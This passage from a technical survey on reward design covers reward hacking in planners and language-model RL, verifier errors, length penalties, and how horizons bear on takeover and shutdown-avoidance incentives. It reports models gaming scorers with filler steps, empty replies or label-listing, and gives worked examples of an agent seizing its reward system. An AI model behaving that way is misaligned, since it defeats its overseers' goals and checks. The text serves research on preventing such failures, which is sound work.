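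They give the example of a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The limit on resources is that the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. To put numbers on this, suppose that the omitted attributes start high at 7, the others start at 1, and none can fall below 0:

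| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the agent gains a lot of something scarce by giving up a little of something plentiful. After the second row, the trade becomes harmful. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers total value by 1.86, so a system that stopped just short of the best proxy score would do noticeably better.

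Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less value per unit of resources as it increases. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the example the floor is 0, which limits the damage. A designer can check whether the agent can trade away each thing the reward omits, and how low each can fall.

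One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the agent may be able to improve very little. In the example, all the resources are in use and revenue and engagement are already equal, so the agent could do nothing useful. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. Before each update, the designer calculates how much value an extra unit of resources would add for each attribute. At the start of the example, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the others, so the proxy counts the right attributes. When all four attributes reach 5, all four figures are 0.1, and the designer should stop the agent or change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that these updates improve the total value as long as the agent doesn't waste resources and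 acts slowly enough for people to respond. The designer must still be able to measure all four attributes from time to time, and a capable agent must not prevent the update.

### When to stop optimising

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the task return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy. They generated grids, trees and random environments, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair to produce ten proxies at different distances from the task reward. They then used value iteration with varying optimisation pressure. The agent chose more randomly at low pressure and nearly always chose the highest-value action at high pressure.

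The task return ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, so the pattern doesn't require a specially designed trap. But because these rewards were random, the rate is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail. The declines were less severe for short-sighted agents.

Proxy B from the three-action task shows why the fall happens. The agent starts by choosing each action a third of the time, then changes these probabilities in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

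| Stage | Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward per step | Task reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First action eliminated | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the agent moves probability from the first action to the second, which raises both rewards. Once the first action's probability reaches zero, the agent can raise the proxy only by taking probability from the third action, which is the best one for the task. It ends up doing no better than it did by choosing at random.

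This geometry gives a stopping rule if the designer knows that the task reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A change that makes an angle φ with the proxy makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the task reward, so it is guaranteed to raise the task return if φ + θ is below 90°. In the table, θ is 60°. The first change has φ = 0°, so it is safe. The second has φ = 60°, which brings the sum to 120°, so the agent should stop at 1.33.

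Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early stopping method avoids the fall, and derive bounds on its regret. But the method can stop too soon. If proxy B had been the task reward, stopping would have reduced the reward by 0.33 per step. The designer also has to estimate θ, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. An exact planner goes straight to the last row, so to use the method, the designer has to make the planner optimise gradually.

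### Comparing the planner with a reference policy

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, not whether the agent did harm. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and the agent achieves 80. The agent has helped if the world would be worth 50 without it, but done harm if the world would be worth 90. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the value without the agent the baseline value.

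Falling below the baseline isn't always a catastrophe, since a robot can do so just by knocking over a vase. They therefore define a second value, the orthogonal value, which is what people would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. It is usually much lower than the baseline, because people have shaped the world to suit themselves. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic the result. This separates a broken vase from the loss of most of what people have built, but the definition involves finding a shortest possible program, so it is more useful for theory than for testing a planner.

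Laidlaw and colleagues use a more practical comparison in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The designer starts with a reference policy, such as the current behaviour of a system that works acceptably. The proxy only has to correlate with the task reward across the states and actions that this policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower task return than the reference policy.

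This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, because it ignores most pairs of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) connects the two definitions by applying hackability to a set containing only the reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. The proxy is then hackable only if optimising it makes the agent perform worse than the reference policy.

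A correlation can break down when the agent visits some states much more often than the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, therefore subtracts from the proxy return a penalty for such differences, based on the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each state-action pair, the new policy's share of visits is squared and then divided by the reference policy's share. The divergence is the sum of these values minus 1.

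Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this by considering every task reward with the given correlation r to the proxy. The agent maximises its return under the worst of them. If the proxy is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and P is the new policy's average proxy reward, the task return per step improves by at least

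r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

measured in standard deviations of the task reward.

For a small example, suppose the reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four situations, where the scaled proxy is 1, 1, −1 and −1, and let r be 0.8. One new policy divides its time equally between the two situations with the high proxy reward, and another spends all its time in the first:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | χ² | ORPO score | Guaranteed improvement |
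|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both good situations | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| First situation only | 1 | 3 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The proxy alone gives the two new policies the same score. With a correlation of 0.8, however, one of the situations it scores as good can be slightly worse than average for the task, as long as the other is much better. A policy that uses only that one may end up worse than the reference. Dividing time between the two protects against this error, so both methods rank the policy that does so higher.

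In experiments in five environments, some modelled on real applications, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than ORPO. The method's guarantee assumes that the designer has the right value of r and that the new policy never enters a situation that the reference policy avoids entirely. The correlation contains no information about those situations, so the task reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

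A designer can estimate r by having people score a sample of steps from the reference policy's logs and comparing their scores with the proxy's. Before running a new plan, the designer can also check what fraction of its time the plan would spend in situations that are rare in the logs or missing from them, because a high r doesn't show that the proxy is accurate in those situations.

Staying close to a reference policy also limits legitimate improvement. Opryshko and colleagues' agent, which screens its own experiences, doesn't need a reference policy, but it needs some initial data without reward hacking. In four small grids and three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults in the reward they were given. Its guarantee depends on accurate estimates of returns, which are hard to ensure in unfamiliar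 states.

### Errors that do no harm

With an exact planner, a reward error of any size is harmless if the best policy still has the highest proxy return. For example, the planner still avoids a bad trajectory if the proxy underestimates its return. A designer can therefore accept large underestimates of reward in states that the best policy never enters.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some reward errors can even speed up training. They study policy-gradient training, which gradually makes outputs with above-average reward more likely. In their simplest setting, the push on each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward.

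Suppose an agent gives a mediocre answer (correct reward 0.6) half the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. The push that training gives each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for the excellent one. Training therefore strengthens the mediocre answer about 21 times as much as the excellent one. If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, the push on the excellent answer rises slightly to 0.01, and the push on the mediocre one becomes negative.

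Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, so underrating them can help. They also find that a wrong reward usually makes little difference if the agent hardly ever produces the output, or if the reward is still below the average at the start of training and the output isn't actually one of the best.

The proofs assume a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single input, although experiments with language models support the general idea. The theory led to new measures of reward quality that give more weight to harmful errors. The standard measure counts how often the reward model picks the better answer. The new measures usually predicted the results of training better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

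A designer who moves a reward from training to planning can't rely on these results. A policy-gradient learner may never be affected by an overrated output that it produces once in a billion attempts, but a planner that compares all the options will choose it immediately. Underrating the mediocre answer also doesn't help a planner, which would have chosen the excellent one anyway.

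## Shaping and length penalties in training language-model agents

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In a decision process that describes this, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, or the next step of reasoning if the designer divides the answer more coarsely. Reinforcement learning trains the model without requiring it to compare alternatives as a planner does. But designers still have to choose a task reward, a discount and any shaping, and several of the mistakes they make in doing so would mislead a planner too.

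### Rewarding the result without discounting

For maths and code, the usual task reward is 1 if the answer matches a known solution or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call the checking program the verifier. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose not to use a neural network as the judge because they found it may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training.

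Designers usually discount little or not at all. Many methods that learn from human feedback treat the whole answer as a single action (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), which leaves no later steps to discount. Two of the step-reward methods described below set γ to 1.

Because answers can be thousands of tokens long, a per-token discount that looks negligible can heavily penalize length. Suppose a model can write 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or write 4,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.999 per token, a reward 4,000 tokens away keeps only 1.8% of its value, so the expected discounted reward is 0.36 for the short answer and 0.02 for the long one. The short answer has the higher expected discounted reward at any γ below about 0.99988.

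### What a length penalty buys

Long answers cost computing time, so designers often charge for length openly. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed price c for each token. The short answer then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 500c and the long one 0.9 − 4,000c. These are equal when

c = (0.9 − 0.6) / (4,000 − 500) ≈ 0.000086,

or about 0.086 per 1,000 tokens. In general, the break-even price is the gain in the probability of being right divided by the number of extra tokens. A third option, a guess of 20 tokens that is right 20% of the time, shows what happens at higher prices:

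| Price per 1,000 tokens | Guess | Short answer | Long answer | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Long |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.70 | Long |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Short |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −3.10 | Guess |

A price per token belongs in the task reward if it matches what the tokens cost. If a right answer is worth $1 and 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent, the correct price is $0.01 per 1,000 tokens. At ten times that price, if a shorter answer saves 3.5 cents' worth of tokens but loses 30 cents of expected value, the saving counts as 35 cents and the model gives the shorter answer. A planner with the same reward would make the same choice, because this calculation doesn't depend on training.

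A fixed penalty per token does the most damage on hard problems. If a 500-token answer has a 1% chance of being right and a 20,000-token answer has a 15% chance, the longer answer earns more expected reward only when the penalty is below about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens. The penalty of 0.05 that preserved the long answer in the table would train the model to give the short answer here.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the length penalty on hard problems. The penalty starts near the maximum length and rises linearly with length. For correct answers, the program multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that solved the problem, raised to a power. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets a tenth of the usual penalty. An answer that reaches the maximum length without finishing always gets the full penalty, so the model can't gain by using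 the maximum length.

In *LACONIC* (2026), the designer chooses a token budget and the program adjusts the size of the length penalty during training. In tests on a small model with budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the average output length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. A budget is easier to choose than a penalty, but the designer should still check the final penalty, because it determines how much accuracy the model will give up to save tokens.

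Some developers want one model to offer several trade-offs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with three levels of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty and length limit.

The training algorithm can also change the effect of a penalty. DeepSeek's developers use GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, two wrong answers of 500 and 4,000 tokens get rewards of −0.005 and −0.04, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1. Without a length penalty, one right and one wrong answer would also get +1 and −1. So when every answer in a group is wrong, a tiny length penalty pushes the model towards brevity as strongly as a correct answer would push it towards correctness. This doesn't happen in planning,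 because a planner compares the rewards without rescaling them.

One remedy is to reward brevity only in correct answers. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a plain length penalty encourages short wrong answers. It instead multiplies the accuracy reward by a length factor, so a wrong answer gets 0 at any length. The model can still trade reliability for brevity. In the running example, the short answer has the higher expected reward whenever the long answer's length factor is less than two thirds of the short one's. A correct answer over the budget also gets 0, so if the budget is too tight for a problem, the model gets no reward for solving it. HMPO uses an adaptive budget, which should make this less common.

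A length penalty is often one of several terms in the reward. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.15 for format, 0.05 for length and up to 0.3 for use of the search tool. The length term runs from 0 to −1, so the longest answers lose 0.05, as much as they would lose from a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy. Format and tool use together add up to 0.45. Unless the tool term depends on the answer being right, a wrong answer with perfect format and tool use scores nearly as much as a right answer with neither. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

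### Why adding up step scores pays for filler

A reward for the final result gives no credit for partial progress. *ProCredit* (2026) argues that such a reward reduces a long attempt to one number and discards information about how much progress the agent made and when. To address this problem, many researchers have tried process reward models, networks that score each step of a solution.

The simplest way to use step scores is to add them to the reward for a right answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on the final result alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data.

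The model had learned to write many short, useless steps, eventually just a single word or an emoji each. Genuine steps in one example scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but the empty ones still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. In the experiments, a right answer had a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would add more reward than a right answer.

The scorer's training may explain part of this. A step was labelled correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An empty step after a good one can easily pass that test.

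A fixed penalty per step doesn't reliably prevent padding. With a penalty of 0.10, an empty step that scores 0.12 still adds 0.02 to the total. In Gao and colleagues' tests on solutions padded by hand, a padded solution could still rank above the original under a length penalty or when the scores were divided by the number of steps. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the collapse in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

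Clip and Delta are two other proposed changes. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so steps below the threshold get a negative reward and all others get zero. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step, which gives the answer, gets only the reward for correctness, and the step before it keeps its whole score. For a four-step solution whose first three scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the Delta rewards are 0.6, −0.5, 0.8 and 0, before adding any reward for correctness. The Delta rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, so adding filler steps later can't raise the total.

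Delta looks like potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but it lacks the same guarantee. With a potential, the shaping rewards from a state onwards add up to the same total whatever the agent does there, whereas Delta's total includes the score of the step the model is choosing. If a right answer has a weight of 5, a difference in that score can outweigh a difference in accuracy of at most 20 percentage points. Delta also suits training better than planning, because each reward depends on a step the model hasn't written yet. A planner that compared whole solutions from the start would count only the first step's score, because the others cancel.

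Clip and Delta together raised accuracy to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from training on the final result alone. Across the six models tested, the gain was mostly below one percentage point, and one model did slightly worse. Clip and Delta prevent the collapse, but on this evidence the step scores then add little accuracy. Scoring complete answers with a learned model did not help, presumably because the verifier already supplied the true result.

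### Paying for progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A step that raises this chance from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.3, restating the question gets about 0, and a mistake gets a negative reward. They relate this method to potential functions, and the rewards along a solution telescope as shaping rewards do.

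The method measures the chance of success of a separate model of middling ability, called the prover. Using the model in training would add nothing, because the standard algorithm already compares each step with that model's average result from the same point. Using a very strong model would be no better, because it can recover from almost any step, so its chance of success hardly changes.

One way to make a prover is to let a model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If a model succeeds with probability p, its chance with K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, this gives:

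| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover should also roughly agree with the trained model about which steps are good. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one training update. The bound is higher when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the model's possible steps, and lower when the two disagree about which steps are good.

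On MATH, training models with 2 and 9 billion parameters with step rewards gave more than 7% higher accuracy than training with a learned reward for the result alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples. The paper reports that earlier automatic step rewards had gained only 1–2%. The smaller untrained model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models in training soon overtook it.

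The training signal credits each step with its own progress, but not with the progress of the steps after it. If it included the later steps, the changes would add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance before the step. That chance is the same whatever the model writes next, so the extra reward would merely repeat the reward for the result. Crediting each step separately adds information, but it gives up the guarantee that comes with a potential, because a step can suit the prover and still be wrong for the model. (MONA, a method in the next section, also withholds credit for later rewards, but for safety.)

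They also report that when the reward was the strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so every rephrasing earned a high reward. This is the same mistake as rewarding an agent for occupying a promising state, which the section on means and ends described.

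*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also rewards improvement, measured by comparing the attempt so far with a reference solution. Unlike ordinary potential-based shaping, it doesn't set the potential to zero when an attempt fails, so failed attempts keep partial credit. This helps when a model almost never succeeds, but it can change which policy is best. For example, if full progress is worth 1, a policy that always stops at 0.9 scores higher than one that finishes 80% of the time and otherwise makes no progress, which averages 0.8.

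### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the step scores but replace their sum with their minimum. They took the idea from systems that choose between finished solutions and often judge each one by its weakest step. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get 0. In practice, they reweight the scores so that low ones dominate the sum.

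The table compares these rules for an invented solution with four good steps that score 0.9 each. The padded version has 40 empty steps inserted before the last one, each scoring 0.12. The figures leave out the reward for a right answer:

| Rule | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | −15.2 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change in score, with zero potential at both ends | 0 | 0 |
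| Minimum score | 0.9 | 0.12 |

The first row describes a fault in the reward itself, so any agent that maximises the total reward will exploit it. A planner can also maximise the minimum score, if its state includes the worst score so far and the reward at each step is the change in that worst score.

In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, on a maths model with 7 billion parameters, training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified results. Using step scores also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as using verified results. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3%.

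Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the scorer, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. The minimum may contribute too, since an extra step can lower it but never raise it. They saw this failure in every run that relied on the scorer alone.

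Another failure occurred when the comparison between answers was changed to measure each step against the average step in other answers. Solutions with more steps lost out, so the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models in other studies either added correct but unnecessary steps or wrote hardly any, and neither behaviour improved accuracy.

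### Rewards that language models write

Language models can also write the reward for another agent. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model divides a task into subtasks, writes a function that measures progress on each, and combines these functions into a potential. The paper concludes that this shaping won't affect whether learning converges. That seems too confident as a practical claim, because some agents in the MiniGrid experiments described earlier got stuck in loops under a correctly formed potential.

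*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines freely written rewards, which have no such form. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function in Python from a description of the task, and a small network then learned from it. In MiniGrid's DoorKey task, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. On the 8 × 8 version, it succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time when the language model could revise its reward up to three times after short trial runs.

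Unrevised rewards were less dependable. In a small task with a gap in a line of lava, the agent succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and only 38% with the model's first attempt at a reward. Most failures occurred because the reward either gave so much for intermediate events that the agent could score well without finishing the task, or read the environment's data incorrectly. By a rough estimate, differences between the written rewards accounted for about 96% of the variation in results in the 8 × 8 DoorKey task, and luck in training accounted for very little.

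It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement, because the revising model, unlike the one-shot model, also received advice about typical faults. When three language models got the same advice with and without revision on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Using the same number of calls and training episodes on a set of separate rewards was also competitive. The advice and the extra attempts may therefore matter more than the diagnosis.

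Comparing trajectories by hand, as was done for the driving rewards, can reveal the first of these faults before training. The study's automatic check needs a trial run because it flags a high average reward combined with a low success rate. It gave false alarms on simulated running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, for example a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies how such errors affect training, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

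Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. Suppose the acceptance rate p rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward then rises by 0.20, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 42%. In their model of training, this happens when the shift towards wrong answers loses more correct answers than higher acceptance adds.

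They identify two causes of growth in q. First, accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a larger share tends to grow faster. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors, if those errors have features in common with correct answers. The second effect can instead keep the errors down.

Both causes concern training, since a planner has no share of wrong answers that grows from one update to the next. But the next result applies to anyone who relies on a verifier. The prompts, answers and verifier labels from training look exactly the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. However long training runs, a monitor needs information about correctness from outside this record to tell the two cases apart.

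A small audit can detect wrong answers that were accepted. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, it takes about 300 checks. Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training updates. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall in correctness. According to their theory, the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward's effect on training.

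Moya and colleagues describe a recent example of such errors, from experiments by Helff and others in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only the labels, and the trained models often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule. Moya and colleagues also cite Khalifa and others, who found that reinforcement learning can amplify exploits a model learned in earlier training.

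Once a model starts making an error that the verifier accepts, the error can spread quickly. In a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the first long, repetitive answers that the verifier marked as correct appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried giving such answers a reward of 0, but the model produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed. A weekly check of the logs would be too slow to catch a failure like this, so training would need an automatic stop based on accuracy on separate problems.

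Wang and colleagues classify known exploits by what they target. The mildest exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery. Others fabricate reasoning to support an answer, exploit a judge's biases, or alter the tests and logs that produce the score. They hypothesise that more capable models move towards the later kinds in this list. This is plausible, but reported cases can't separate the effect of capability from that of longer training or weaker rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites evidence that learning to exploit rewards in training may lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, including sabotage.

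### Searching with the same scores

Language models also use learned scores to search while answering, which is much closer to planning. In the simplest method, the model writes many solutions and a scorer picks one. Cheng and colleagues had their scorer choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, and the chosen solution was correct 62.6% of the time. A single solution was correct 42.4% of the time, and the most common answer among the 1,024 was correct 57.4% of the time. Their models had learned to exploit this same scorer, but the solutions here came from a model that had never trained against it, so they were much less likely to contain the mistakes that it scores highly.

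Beam search applies the scores before solutions are complete. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by several possible steps, and discards all but the best. Setlur and colleagues found that ranking partial solutions only by their chance of success can discard useful steps. In one of their examples, the ranking keeps a step that lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising position and discards one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position. Adding the prover's measure of progress made the search more than 8% more accurate than picking from complete solutions with an outcome scorer. A prover with four attempts did better than one with two or 32.

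Like the designed rewards for limited planners, this bonus makes up for a limit of the search, which can keep only a few candidates.

A wider search also finds verifier errors that training might never reach. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but the verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of its answers. If the model makes a single attempt, the verifier will almost certainly reject it, and the user will know it failed. If the model makes 1,000 attempts and the system returns any accepted answer, the user gets a wrong answer marked as correct 63% of the time.

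## Limiting the horizon to limit the harm from a wrong reward

A deeper search, like a wider one, gives a planner more chances to exploit an error in its reward. In the three-state example, the faulty proxy did harm only when γ was high. A designer who doubts the reward can therefore shorten the horizon. The extreme case is a myopic agent, which optimises only the reward of the current step or a very short period.

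### When taking control stops paying

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for doing its job. It could instead spend 20 steps without reward taking over the system that issues its reward, and then receive 3 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, the takeover yields more reward if 3γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above 0.947. An undiscounted planner that searches d steps ahead compares d with 3(d − 20), so it takes over if d is above 30.

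If control is worth 100 per step, the takeover is worthwhile for the planner at any γ above 0.794, or at a search depth of 21. So the discount needed for safety depends on how much control is worth, which the designer may not know. A search of 20 steps or fewer rules out the takeover however much control is worth, as long as the planner doesn't add a score for the last state it reaches.

### How the discount affects keeping options open

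Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this without assuming a particular reward. They say optimal policies tend to take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions. They assume finitely many states, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that follows an optimal policy.

For a small example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or walk into a hall. From the hall it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. Every state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutting down is then optimal with probability ½ − γ/4, and with nine rooms the probability is ½ − 0.4γ:

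| γ | Shutdown optimal, three rooms | Shutdown optimal, nine rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 14% |
| Close to 1 | 25% | 10% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the two states it can reach next, so the rooms' rewards don't affect its choice. Turner and colleagues observe the same of their own example. When γ is close to 1, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is higher than every room's.

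They define the power of a state as its average optimal value over a range of rewards, leaving out the reward for being there now and rescaling so that a longer horizon doesn't inflate the figure:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

With three rooms, the hall has a power of 0.75 and the shutdown state has a power of 0.5 for every γ between 0 and 1. Walking into the hall therefore always gives the agent more power, but a myopic agent has no particular tendency to go there. The paper proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

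Counting reward functions doesn't show how often designers write them or how often training produces agents that pursue them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises this objection to a related result by Krakovna and Kramár. They take a reward function for which shutting down is optimal and swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, shutdown is no longer optimal. When there are many such states, only a small minority of reward functions favour shutdown. The count predicts what a trained agent will do only if training leaves all these reward functions equally likely, which Thorstad finds implausible. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake, even though it has never seen one.

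That criticism of the prediction seems right, but it doesn't affect the role of the discount. In both results, the incentive to avoid shutdown comes from rewards that arrive later. A low γ may still leave a different incentive. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* suggests that greedier optimal policies might gather short-term power instead.

### What a short horizon doesn't prevent

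A short-sighted agent wastes resources. If it can strip a fishing ground for a reward of 10 now or collect a reward of 1 per step forever, it strips the ground whenever γ is below 0.9 or it searches fewer than ten steps ahead. A low γ or a short search makes the agent give little or no weight to the later benefits of a takeover, but also to those of conservation and to delayed penalties.

A capable agent may also need very few steps to do harm. If the takeover above took 3 steps instead of 20, the agent would choose it at any γ above 0.693, or at a search depth of 5. Some harm takes only one step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that would not be enough separately. A chatbot that flatters its user is doing single-step reward hacking, which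 no limit on the horizon discourages. The designer has to choose steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

The third objection is that a network trained on immediate rewards may still behave in ways that serve distant ends, much as language models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. A planner with a search depth of 5, by contrast, ignores the sixth step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and add that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. Short-horizon training removes an incentive to make long plans, but not necessarily the ability or habit of making them.

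Even for exact planners, a shorter horizon isn't always safer or less effective. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. A myopic agent can also take the first step of a long reward hack because that step happens to give an immediate reward. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for the hack. Their view is plausible but unproven.

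### Whose foresight the reward contains

A myopic agent can do useful long-term work if its reward is higher for steps that lead to good outcomes later. For example, a planner that looks only one step ahead chooses optimally if it scores the states it could reach with the optimal value function V*. But V* is defined by a reward function. If that is the reward the designer doubts, the agent follows the same plan as a long-horizon planner, and the short horizon doesn't limit the harm from errors in the reward.

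The alternative is for a person to judge how useful each step seems for the rest of the task. Consider a grid where an agent gets 1 for pushing a box into a hole and −0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the double score takes 15. The first move can go towards the hole or towards the camera, and a move in the wrong direction costs two extra steps:

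| Foresight added to the next reward | Towards the hole | Towards the camera | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | −0.01 | Tie |
| V* of the given reward | 1.83 | 1.85 | Block the camera |
| Value of continuing as the overseer intends | 0.94 | 0.92 | Use the hole |

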